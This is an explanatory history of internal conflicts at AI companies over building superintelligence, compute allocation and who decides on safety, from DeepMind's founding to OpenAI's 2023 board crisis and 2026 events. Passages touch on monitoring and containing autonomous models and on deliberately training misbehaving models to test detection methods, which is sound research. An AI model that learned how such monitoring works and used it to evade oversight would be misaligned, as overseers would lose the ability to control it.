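# Pressure to build superintelligence inside AI companies, and the conflicts it causes

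## Superintelligence as a company goal, and who decides on safety

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Several of the largest AI developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, now say they aim to build it. In 2025, Meta and Microsoft each opened a research group with "superintelligence" in its name. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI compete with them for researchers, chips and customers.

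Building superintelligence is expensive, and most companies pursuing it also sell products. Typically, a research group builds new models and a product group turns them into services that earn money. Both need computing power (compute) and the chief executive's support. The resulting disputes run from 2010, when DeepMind's founders set out to build general AI inside a private company, to the end of 2026. They matter to outsiders because the executives who settle disputes over chips and launch dates often also decide whether a model is safe enough to train or release.

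### What the companies mean by the word

Definitions of superintelligence usually start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Companies disagree about that term too. OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, defines AGI in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) as the point at which an AI can match people at all tasks, and superintelligence as performance far beyond that. A system that outperformed people at most paid work but failed at everything else would be AGI under the Charter but not under Suleyman's definition.

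For some years a great deal of money depended on the definition of AGI, because Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once OpenAI achieved it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording of that arrangement over time. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had privately agreed to define AGI as the point when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test has little to do with the definition in OpenAI's Charter, since a very profitable chatbot could pass it without outperforming people at most work. Microsoft (2025) then announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. On 27 April 2026 the companies made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology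 progress", which Willison read as the end of the clause.

OpenAI's definition of "superintelligence" has also changed. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, used the term for systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". A later OpenAI policy paper, which The Decoder reported on, defines it more specifically as systems "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when AI assists them". This is a harder test, and it gets harder each year as humans get better tools.

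By the end of 2026, Altman and Brockman were proposing limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They suggested measuring this with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, together with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that scores from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has the most detailed definition of superintelligence, but it still has no agreed way to tell how close any company is to building it.

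Microsoft calls its goal "humanist superintelligence", which Suleyman defines in his essay as "incredibly advanced AI capabilities that always work for, in service of, people". He expects such systems to specialise in particular fields. His example is a medical system that, by Microsoft's figures, solved 85% of the diagnostic puzzles in a *New England Journal of Medicine* series, where doctors reach about 20% at most. But a system confined to medicine is not superintelligence in the usual sense. On Microsoft AI's website, Suleyman also defines the term by control, as advanced AI "designed to remain controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to humanity". ("Aligned" means that a system acts as people intend.) This definition states a design aim but includes no way to establish that a finished system meets it. Suleyman did accept a trade-off, and Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence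 team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published the letter *Personal Superintelligence* on 30 July 2025, a month after he had gathered Meta's AI work into a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" but did not define it. He described a consumer product, an assistant that "knows us deeply", runs on devices such as glasses, and helps each person pursue their own aims. He contrasted his approach with that of unnamed others in the industry who, he wrote, want to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work.

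Safe Superintelligence Inc., the start-up that Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It too gives no threshold for what counts as superintelligence. It uses the word mostly to say that it will make no other products in the meantime.

### Why a company declares the goal

The companies say they are building superintelligence mainly because they believe in it, and there is no good reason to dismiss this. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever said they expected the technology to lead to a much better world. They also thought that stopping it would be risky and nearly impossible, because costs were falling and the number of developers was growing. Altman later ranked the work of staff on current products second when he wrote on his blog, "We love our current products, but we are here for the glorious future." The press covered the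 post under the headline *OpenAI is turning its attention to ‘superintelligence’*.

The second of the 2023 reasons assumes a rival. If someone else will build superintelligence anyway, a company can present its own haste as a precaution. Microsoft's case is more ordinary. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and had capped the size of the models it could train. After the companies renegotiated, Microsoft announced a superintelligence team, and Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) treated the move as an attempt to catch up in a crowded race. Suleyman rejects "narratives about a race to AGI", but his rejection is less persuasive than his account, in the same essay, of "immense competitive pressure" and a collective action problem in which developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster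 than careful ones.

The declarations also serve as job advertisements, sometimes openly. Suleyman ends his essay by inviting applications and mentioning a new cluster of advanced chips, because researchers who want to train large models choose employers with the computing power to do it. Safe Superintelligence Inc. offers recruits "an opportunity to do your life's work" without distraction from product cycles.

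Investors' motives are harder to determine, since few of them explain themselves in public. In a 2019 passage that Willison reproduces, OpenAI wrote that its research needed a lot of capital for computing power and that building a product to pay for it "would mean changing our focus". It chose to license its technology to Microsoft instead. Safe Superintelligence Inc. claims that its investors and business model protect it from short-term commercial pressure. A distant and enormous goal plausibly helps a company find patient investors and gives them a reason to accept years of losses, though they still want a return.

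### What the groups compete for

Compute is the clearest case, because a chip can't be used to train a model and run a product for customers at the same time. A hypothetical company with 1,000 chips uses 600 for a training run, 300 for a live product and 100 for safety tests. The training run needs 36,000 chip-days, so it takes 60 days. The safety tests need 2,000 chip-days, so they take 20 days.

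Now the product gains users and needs 50 more chips. If the company takes them from the training run, that run takes about 65 days instead of 60. If it takes them from the safety tests, the tests take 40 days instead of 20. With a launch date already fixed, the company would have to run half the tests or postpone the launch. Losing 50 chips slows safety work the most because its share is small. For the same reason, moving 50 chips from training to safety would cut the tests to roughly 13 days and lengthen the training run by only about five.

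Real safety measures can add more overhead than in this example. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring of its models at about 20%. That overhead would add 12 days to the invented training run. eWeek (2026), in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, described containing increasingly autonomous models as a growing cost of developing the most capable AI models.

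Staff are also scarce. An engineer who can keep a large training run stable can also make the live product faster or build a test for dangerous behaviour, so the research, product and safety groups can each make a case for her time. The product group usually holds user data because it runs the services that collect it, but researchers want that data for training. This dispute matters more at Meta than elsewhere because Meta wants to build an assistant that knows its users deeply, which requires data about them.

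The chief executive's attention matters because it determines which groups win the other contests. A group whose leader talks to the chief executive every day can get chips, hires and exceptions that a group three levels down has to request in writing.

Staff may also disagree about when to release a model. Product staff may want it out before a competitor's, researchers may want another month of training, and safety staff need time with something close to the finished model, which puts much of their work at the end of the schedule. The pace of releases can also change the tests themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's written policy on severe risks, gives more frequent releases as a reason to adopt evaluations that can keep up with a faster pace, with occasional deeper studies to check that the quicker tests still work. That may be sensible engineering, but it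 also means that OpenAI adapted its testing method to its release schedule.

### Who can take a safety decision

A safety decision is a choice to train, test, release, restrict or stop a model on grounds of risk, or to give resources to such work. OpenAI stated in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that no one should deploy superintelligent systems "without being able to robustly align and control them". The practical difficulty is deciding who judges whether this condition is met. OpenAI's published rules specify in some detail who does this for its own models. Other companies have different committees and titles, so the decision chain below is one example of how a laboratory can divide the work.

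The research lead usually acts first, by choosing what to train, at what size and with what access to tools. These look like technical choices, and many of them come long before anyone discusses a launch, but they can create risks before the launch too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers three stages: research, internal use and public release.

The safety team tests the model and proposes protections. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) described OpenAI's head of preparedness as leading the technical strategy for tracking severe risks. The team's findings go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments. OpenAI wrote in an account of its Preparedness Framework that the group can recommend approving a release, running further tests or strengthening protections. The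 group also approves the company's threat models, which are written accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. On releases, though, the safety team and the committee only advise. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership, headed by the chief executive, "can approve or reject" the recommendations.

The board sits above the leadership, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. A board can overrule or dismiss a chief executive, but it meets only occasionally and depends heavily on what managers tell it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI until 2021, joined its nonprofit board and the safety committee in September 2026. But on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm, he is an observer without a vote, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

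Some rules limit what the people in this chain can do. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote in September 2026 that the company had introduced a mandatory alignment test before wider internal use of Astra, its most advanced model at the time. A research lead cannot skip a mandatory test as easily as a piece of advice, but the company can still rewrite the rule. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach in May, and Constantin reported that the company was rewriting the document by August. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, conceded that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for such risks.

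### How to read the evidence

Most accounts of conflict inside these companies come from unnamed staff, leaked memos or people who have left. These are often the only first-hand sources, and staff may have good reasons to stay anonymous. But these people see only one part of a large organisation, and some have lost the argument they describe. An account deserves more trust when the person witnessed the events, when several people confirm it independently, or when a document supports it.

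Companies often deny these accounts, and their denials need the same care. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to an update to Constantin's article *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). The two statements may conflict less than they seem to, because a company can move people and duties out of a team that keeps its name. The disbanding remains a disputed report until there is evidence of who does the work now.

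Sworn testimony carries more weight because a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, and opposing lawyers can ask questions that an interviewer missed. Witnesses can still forget, and they have their own interests. Published documents are good evidence of what a company promised on a given date, but weaker evidence of what it did afterwards. Leaks are still necessary, as the AGI clause shows. The Charter was public for years, but the reported $100 billion test came to light through documents that OpenAI had given to investors.

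It also helps to ask whom a statement serves. OpenAI has said that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and that this hurt its competitive position, InfoCom reported. Outsiders can look for signs of a pause, such as a late release, but the competitive harm is OpenAI's own estimate, offered in support of common standards that would also bind its rivals. Lehane made his concession about self-made rules while arguing for federal legislation that OpenAI wanted, so it deserves less weight than a statement that appears to go against an employer's interest normally would.

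Christiano asked the public to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outside verification is still limited. Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. When the programme began in November, the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the pre-approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

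## 2010 to spring 2023: DeepMind and OpenAI seek money without giving up control

The argument over who should control general AI began before any company had a superintelligence group. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI thought the technology was too important to leave to an ordinary company, but both organizations then needed more money than anyone would give without wanting a say in return.

### DeepMind's bid for autonomy

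Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI. In a message to staff published by Google DeepMind (2023), Hassabis recalled that many people then thought this was science fiction. Google bought the company in January 2014 and kept the price secret. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), a report by the news agency AFP, cited estimates of $400 million to $500 million.

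As part of the deal, Google promised to set up an ethics and safety board. Jaan Tallinn, an early DeepMind investor who had not seen the details of the negotiations, said that as far as he knew Google's offer wasn't the highest, and that DeepMind took it partly because of the board, according to The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*. Suleyman was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for the board, according to *Book review*, a discussion of Sebastian Mallaby's DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*.

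Outsiders first heard of this board, which was meant for general AI, through a leak, and they learned very little about it. In January 2016 Hassabis said that DeepMind had convened it and that its main purpose so far was to educate its own members. A year later, DeepMind still refused to name the members. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the silence, telling The Guardian that a board concerned with long-term questions should do its work well rather than quickly. His argument supports working slowly more than it supports secrecy. For its projects with British hospitals, DeepMind had appointed a separate panel with public members, whom Suleyman described as unpaid and free to speak publicly.

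DeepMind's managers also spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure. One proposal would have given DeepMind the legal form that non-profit groups use. People familiar with the plans said the founders believed that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as what they were researching. Google ended the talks in April 2021. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the news a month later, and Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) excerpted the story.

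Google objected that the plan made no sense after it had put so much money into DeepMind. In effect, DeepMind was asking Google to keep paying for the research while giving up control of the results. According to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019. That was more than the £400 million Google had reportedly paid for the company. Google's executives also saw AI as the company's future and wanted DeepMind to find commercial uses for its research. DeepMind's work had improved battery life on Android phones and lowered energy costs in Google's data centres, but the financial benefits were unclear.

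After the sale, DeepMind had little to bargain with, except perhaps the chance that its researchers would leave. *The Economist* had reported in 2019 that the original ethics board would own any AGI that DeepMind created, which would have been a major concession by Google. But in 2021 Hassabis told staff that a different board, made up mostly of senior Google executives, would review DeepMind's research and its uses. DeepMind said publicly that it still had "operational autonomy". This may well have been true of its daily research, but DeepMind did not have the final say over what Google could do with a powerful system.

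### OpenAI's founders argue about compute and control

Google's position in AI was one of the reasons for starting OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection that came out mostly through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

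In an email that November, Altman proposed a non-profit whose bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Employment contracts would refer to the rule. OpenAI (2024) published the email with others in its own defence. The proposal avoided the weakness in DeepMind's position, because OpenAI's board would have no parent company above it. Musk doubted that a pure non-profit was the best structure and suggested an ordinary company alongside a non-profit.

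At first the founders did not expect success to depend mainly on computing power. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever told Musk that AI lacked key ideas, that top people produce them, and that massive clusters of machines "play a less important role". By June 2017 he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. OpenAI was then training a system to play the video game Dota 2, and every experiment on a simplified version of the game used more than 1,000 processor cores.

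He explained that a large cluster had once let a laboratory run many experiments side by side but could not make one big experiment finish much sooner, so a university with few machines could still compete with Google. Then researchers learned to spread a single experiment over hundreds of chips, which let them run an experiment 100 times larger in about the same time. After that, he said, a laboratory without a large cluster could no longer run the experiments that mattered most.

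In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI research group, had around 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that researchers use to train models. OpenAI had 600, and he wanted 5,000. He said DeepMind had rented 5,000 from Brain for a single project, AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go. These were a competitor's guesses about Google, but they influenced what OpenAI thought it needed.

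Donations could have paid for OpenAI's next step, reaching 5,000 GPUs, which Sutskever estimated would cost at most $12 million for equipment and $5 million to $6 million for a year's running costs. But he expected hardware spending to grow exponentially each year, and thought AGI would need hardware worth up to $10 billion. By its own figures in Fortune (2024), OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors as a non-profit. The total, roughly $135 million, is a little over 1% of $10 billion.

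In the summer of 2017 the founders, Musk included, agreed to create a for-profit company but could not agree on who would control it. Shivon Zilis, a go-between, reported that Musk seemed unwilling to accept less than 50% to 60% of the shares. In September Greg Brockman and Sutskever told Musk in an email that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", Futurism reported.

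The two men also wrote to Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement during the negotiations, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. This was six years before OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023. Unlike the worry of DeepMind's founders, which was about a corporation owning AGI, the worry at OpenAI was about particular people, and it arose before OpenAI had anything close to AGI.

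OpenAI rejected Musk's terms. Musk then argued that OpenAI would fail unless it merged with Tesla, his car company, and he resigned as co-chair in February 2018. That December he wrote, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." Three months later OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company inside the non-profit. Investors could earn returns up to a fixed limit, and any returns beyond that would go to the non-profit, whose board kept control.

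Microsoft's money then paid for computing power. The AGI clause in Microsoft's licence was another attempt to raise money without giving up control. It let OpenAI sell Microsoft access to the technology it built before AGI, but withhold AGI itself. On paper, this was much better protection than DeepMind ever obtained from Google. But OpenAI needed more compute each year, which gave Microsoft leverage whenever the two companies renegotiated.

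The emails are unusually direct evidence of what the founders feared in 2017, although OpenAI selected many of them and redacted parts. From further exhibits released at the 2026 trial, The Verge concluded that Musk had largely drafted OpenAI's mission and stressed the importance of a non-profit. That emphasis is somewhat at odds with his demand for majority ownership. No court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its original purpose. The jury found only that Musk had sued too late, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims.

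### Anthropic and the case for building frontier models

Dario Amodei, a senior OpenAI researcher, left the company at the end of 2020. He and his sister Daniela founded Anthropic in 2021 with five other former colleagues, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

Before he left OpenAI, Amodei was a driving force behind GPT-3, the model from which ChatGPT descends, according to a profile in CMSWire. NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Dario Amodei Explains Why He Left Sam Altman's OpenAI* lists his belief in scaling among his main reasons for leaving. Scaling means making models larger and training them with more data and compute, which Amodei expected to keep improving them. If he was right, it mattered a great deal who ran the company building them.

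Amodei has been vague about what went wrong. At the Council on Foreign Relations he said that OpenAI had claimed it would build the technology in the right way, but that he and his colleagues doubted its leadership. He declined to give reasons. In 2026 he told Bloomberg that there was no point in arguing with someone when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them" (Business Today, 2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reported that his aim was a more trusted model. These accounts are consistent, but they come from the head of a competitor that presents itself as the more trustworthy company. Without particulars, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a commitment or just had different priorities.

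Anthropic's founders made it a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests with a stated mission, but they still needed large investors. By September 2023 Anthropic had raised billions of dollars from companies including Amazon and Google. Google had refused DeepMind its independence two years earlier. This legal form also does not rule out concentrated control. Musk had registered a public benefit corporation in September 2017 as the proposed new OpenAI, during the negotiation in which Brockman and Sutskever warned him about absolute control.

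Anthropic's founders said that frontier models, those among the most capable when released, could be dangerous, so the company needed an argument for building them. The argument starts from the premise in Altman's 2015 email that other people will build powerful AI anyway. On this view, a careful company that stays out doesn't prevent the danger and loses any influence over it.

The next claim is that safety researchers need a frontier model of their own. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable models, so researchers can't find or fix it by studying weak ones. Some safety methods also need a capable model, such as those in which one AI system checks another's work. Outsiders who can only query a competitor's finished product can't change its training.

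Such models cost too much for a university or charity to build, so the company has to sell products and attract investors. Its supporters think a successful company can also show that safety measures are compatible with good products, and customers and staff may then expect the same from its competitors. Governments also listen more to a company that builds the technology than to one that only comments on it. And if one developer gains a decisive lead, the world is better off if it takes the risks seriously. Amodei has defended this strategy against critics who call him a "doomer". He rejects the label and traces his stance on AI partly to his father's death from a disease in 2006, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*.

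The main objection is that a new company adds to the competition it hopes to restrain. Every founder can say that AI is coming anyway, and each one who acts on that belief makes it more likely to come true. Studying frontier models doesn't obviously require selling them or trying to beat everyone else's. A company that depends on sales also comes under the pressure it set out to resist. The argument therefore works only if the company stays careful under that pressure, and Anthropic's policy changes of 2026 cast doubt on that assumption.

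The disagreement is partly about how much a new company would speed up safety research and how much it would speed up the building of a very advanced system. Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers need 12 more years to learn how to control such a system, and existing companies will build one in 10. The safety work will be two years late. A new company makes safety research 50% faster, which cuts the 12 years to eight. If the added competition brings the system forward to year nine, the safety work finishes a year early. If it brings the system forward to year five, the work is three years late, and the world would have been safer without the new company. Nobody can measure either effect with much confidence, and founders have an obvious interest in believing that their company makes the world safer.

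The history up to 2023 gives the objection a good deal of support, because distrust of existing laboratories kept leading people to start new ones. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google. In early 2016, Musk urged OpenAI to adopt "a high sense of urgency" because DeepMind's chances were rising each year. Anthropic's founders later wanted an alternative to OpenAI, and Musk, who had left OpenAI, started xAI in March 2023.

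AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models, but OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT in November 2022 after hearing a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product, according to Mallaby (*Book review*). Anthropic had built such a product but was not about to release it. If this account is right, Anthropic's existence sped up a competitor even though Anthropic held back its own product. Once consumers had taken to ChatGPT, Mallaby writes, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled".

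This story warrants some caution because Mallaby's book draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, and Hassabis competes with OpenAI. OpenAI might also have released ChatGPT soon afterwards without any rumour. The episode is therefore decent evidence that competition affected the timing of a launch, but it cannot settle whether Anthropic has made AI more dangerous overall.

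### Google merges Brain and DeepMind

Google's researchers had invented much of the technology behind ChatGPT, including the transformer, the model design it runs on. But ChatGPT's growth and how quickly Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its products caught Google off guard, Data Center Dynamics reported. Five months after ChatGPT's success, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime", and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn.

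DeepMind's leaders had been asking for more distance from Google for years, but on 20 April 2023 Google merged DeepMind and Google Brain into a single unit, Google DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, expected one team with Google's computing resources to "significantly accelerate" progress (Alba and Love, 2023: *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). Hassabis also promised speed, and told staff that the change would help them build more capable systems "safely and responsibly".

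Hassabis became chief executive of the merged unit. Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Brain, became chief scientist of both Google DeepMind and Google Research and reported directly to Pichai. The Next Web reported that Dean's first large project was a series of models that could handle several kinds of data. These models became Gemini. The rest of the leadership came from both DeepMind and Brain, and Google set up a scientific board to oversee the unit's research, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023).

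Brain stopped being a separate unit, and its researchers now worked under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. DeepMind gave up its remaining separation from Google's business. Two years earlier, Hassabis had failed to keep AGI out of a single corporation's control, and he was now running Google's main effort to build it. He may have gained influence over safety, since he led the people who would train Google's most capable models. Anthropic's founders could have made the same argument for working inside an AI company.

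The merger also changed the internal competition for compute. In his 2017 email, Sutskever had passed on a rumour that Brain's experiments used up everyone's quotas at DeepMind. One unit with one chief executive could settle such disputes more easily, but individual researchers had less room to pursue their own projects. According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), Hassabis moved researchers onto shared code and set them defined goals, a method he had learned while making video games. The digest credits this approach with helping Gemini outrank OpenAI on benchmarks within two and a half years. It only summarises an interview with Mallaby, so these details are less certain than the merger's official terms.

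Researchers' freedom to publish was also at risk. DeepMind had built its reputation by regularly publishing papers, many of them in leading journals, and scientists often choose an employer for the chance to publish. But after OpenAI used the transformer, which Google had published in 2017, to build ChatGPT, Google's managers had a strong commercial reason to hold back useful results, though that does not prove they did so. Researchers who wanted to publish were now in the same unit as managers who wanted to protect a product, working on the same models.

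The arrangement lasted a little over three years. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the unit's chairman, while Google struggled to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Dean and several colleagues left at the same time to start another AI company, with Google as an investor.

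## 2023 to 2024: OpenAI's safety researchers compete for compute and time

On 5 July 2023, less than three months after Google merged its AI laboratories, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

### The Superalignment pledge

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and that nobody knew how to steer it. At the time, developers trained models to behave well largely by having people rate their answers, which stops working once the answers are too complicated for people to judge.

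The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, then run it on a vast scale. The researchers would use AI models to help people judge other models' work, and would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside a model. They would also deliberately train some models to misbehave and check that their methods detected the misbehaviour. All of this takes a lot of computing power, so a shortage of chips would limit the research.

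OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike wrote at the time that this was "not a small amount" of compute and that it impressed him, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

The promise was hard to check, because OpenAI did not say how much compute it had secured. "Secured" might include chips ordered but not yet installed. The schedule was also unclear. One person familiar with the team told Fortune's AI editor that OpenAI never explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or little at first and most at the end.

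These readings produce very different amounts of compute. Suppose a company had secured 10,000 chips by July 2023. If the team received 20% in each year, it would have 2,000 chips from the start, but at 5% a year it would have 500. The company could also leave most of the total until the end, providing 100 chips in each of the first three years and 1,700 in the fourth. Depending on the reading, a team with 100 chips after ten months could have a twentieth of what it was promised by then, or all of it.

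The words "to date" also kept the amount fixed as OpenAI grew. If the same company later had 100,000 chips, 2,000 of them would be only 2% of its compute. Some readers missed this. The South China Morning Post, for example, described the pledge as 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured over the next four years. OpenAI also dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected many teams to contribute, so it could count work done elsewhere in the company toward the pledge. Promising a named team a specific number of chip-hours each quarter would have been much easier to verify.

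### The board removes Altman

On 17 November 2023, four months after the pledge, Sutskever and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, removed Sam Altman as chief executive. In their public statement, they said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but they gave no examples.

Greg Brockman resigned in protest, hundreds of employees threatened to follow, and Microsoft moved to hire Altman, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that the board's wording was not enough for a company that had invested so much, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’* reported. Nadella also feared that the staff would leave en masse.

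Within days Sutskever signed a petition for Altman's return. He later called signing it a "Hail Mary" and said that otherwise "the company would be destroyed". Altman was back in charge after five days. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, while D'Angelo stayed.

OpenAI's non-profit board had the legal control that DeepMind's founders had failed to get from Google, including the power to dismiss the chief executive. But Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and could hire its employees. Once most of the staff were ready to leave, the directors could keep Altman out only by risking the company. They had made staff more likely to leave by giving so little explanation for dismissing him. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal.

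### Whether safety was the cause

The early official accounts contradicted the common description of Altman's removal as a fight between directors who wanted to slow AI down and a chief executive who wanted to speed it up. Emmett Shear, who briefly served as interim chief executive, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. In March 2024 OpenAI summarised a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the board had removed him because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. WilmerHale also concluded that his conduct did not require removal. OpenAI's new board had commissioned the review and did not publish the full report, so outsiders could not check the reasoning.

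In a later deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. He recommended firing Altman. He sent the memo by disappearing email and did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman.

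The memo is better evidence of what Sutskever believed than of what Altman did. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people he named. He said in the deposition that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that the board's inexperience had led it to rush the process.

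In a recorded deposition presented at the trial in May 2026, Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026). Sutskever's memo seems to describe the same episode, which involved GPT-4 Turbo. Under questioning, Sutskever conceded that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

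This is the most direct link between the removal and safety, because it concerns a specific check on a specific release. Murati apparently considered Altman's dishonesty a serious problem, but she still wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She feared that OpenAI would fall apart, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

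Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to board oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She had said in a May 2024 podcast that Altman several times gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had been extremely concerned that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling directors.

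The directors who voted to remove Altman also disagreed with each other. In October 2023, Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported asking her to leave the board. On the weekend after Altman's removal, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever opposed it and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.

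Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that this could be consistent with the company's mission, and Sutskever disagreed. The mission was to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, and in Toner's view there was no special reason to preserve a company that could no longer do this safely. This disagreement was about safety, but it arose after the board had fired Altman, so it does not explain the firing.

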